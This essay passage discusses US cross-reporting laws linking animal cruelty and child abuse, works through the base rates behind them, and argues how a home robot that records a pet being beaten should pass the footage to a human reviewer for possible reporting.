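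Bishop (2021), in *Detailed Discussion of Cross-Reporting Laws for Child Abuse and Animal Abuse*, counts 20 American states that required veterinarians to report animal cruelty as of October 2020. Twelve states and the District of Columbia had cross-reporting laws, which require or allow child-protection workers to report suspected animal cruelty, require animal-control officers to report suspected child abuse, or both. Illinois exempts child-protection workers from reporting animal cruelty if doing so would interfere with protecting a child. The District of Columbia gives child-protection workers two business days to report, or six hours if the animal is in immediate danger.

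Cross-reporting rests on evidence that violence towards pets and violence towards people often occur in the same homes. Bishop cites a study that asked women whether a partner had injured or killed one of their pets. Among those living in domestic-violence shelters, 54% answered yes, against 5% of those who had not suffered abuse. This shows how often violent partners hurt pets, but a robot that sees a man hurt a pet needs the probability that he is also violent to his partner, which depends on how common partner violence is.

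Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 couples with pets live with such violence, and that 27 of those 50 men hurt the pet, as do about 48 of the other 950. A man who hurts his pet then has a 36% chance of being violent to his partner, which is about seven times the 5% rate among all the couples but still less than even. The real chance may be lower, because women in shelters have often suffered the most serious violence, and Bishop notes that men who commit it are also more likely to harm pets. Evidence from Connecticut suggests it may be higher, since almost half of the state's animal-cruelty reports over two years had a link to child endangerment, although these were cases serious enough for somebody to report.

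### When a home robot sees a dog beaten

If a laundry robot's camera shows its owner beating the dog with a belt, the robot's maker could treat this as a wrong to the dog or as a sign of danger to the people in the house. Immanuel Kant would have favoured the second view, because he thought that people have no duties to animals themselves, but that cruelty to animals makes a person hard towards other people.

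Kant's view is weak if the man who beats his dog lives alone and never has visitors. The robot can then infer little from the beating about danger to anyone else, but the dog suffers just as much as it would in a crowded house. The warning view can also lead a robot to accuse people of the wrong thing. A robot that reported every owner who hurt a pet as a likely child abuser would send investigators to many families where nobody had hurt a child.

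The robot should therefore treat the beating first as a wrong to the dog, and any report should describe what it saw. A dog can't tell anyone what happened, so the recording may be the only evidence. A reviewer still needs to check the recording, as with suspected child abuse, because a man who drags a dog roughly by the collar may be pulling it away from a hot stove. If the clip plainly shows a beating, she can send it to the local animal-welfare agency and mention that children live in the house, so that trained people can decide whether to check on the children. In states without cross-reporting between animal-welfare and child-protection agencies, she may have to contact both. A man who kills a wild rat in his kitchen with a shovel has probably broken no law, and the robot should leave him alone.

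Sometimes a person who hurts an animal is also acting against another person. Bishop describes a man who repeatedly punched his dog in front of his girlfriend's daughter and told her that this was what happened to dogs or children who disobeyed. A robot that saw and heard this would have witnessed a direct threat to the girl, so it wouldn't need statistics about pets and families. The reviewer should report it to child protection as well, and help for the dog shouldn't have to wait while that agency investigates.
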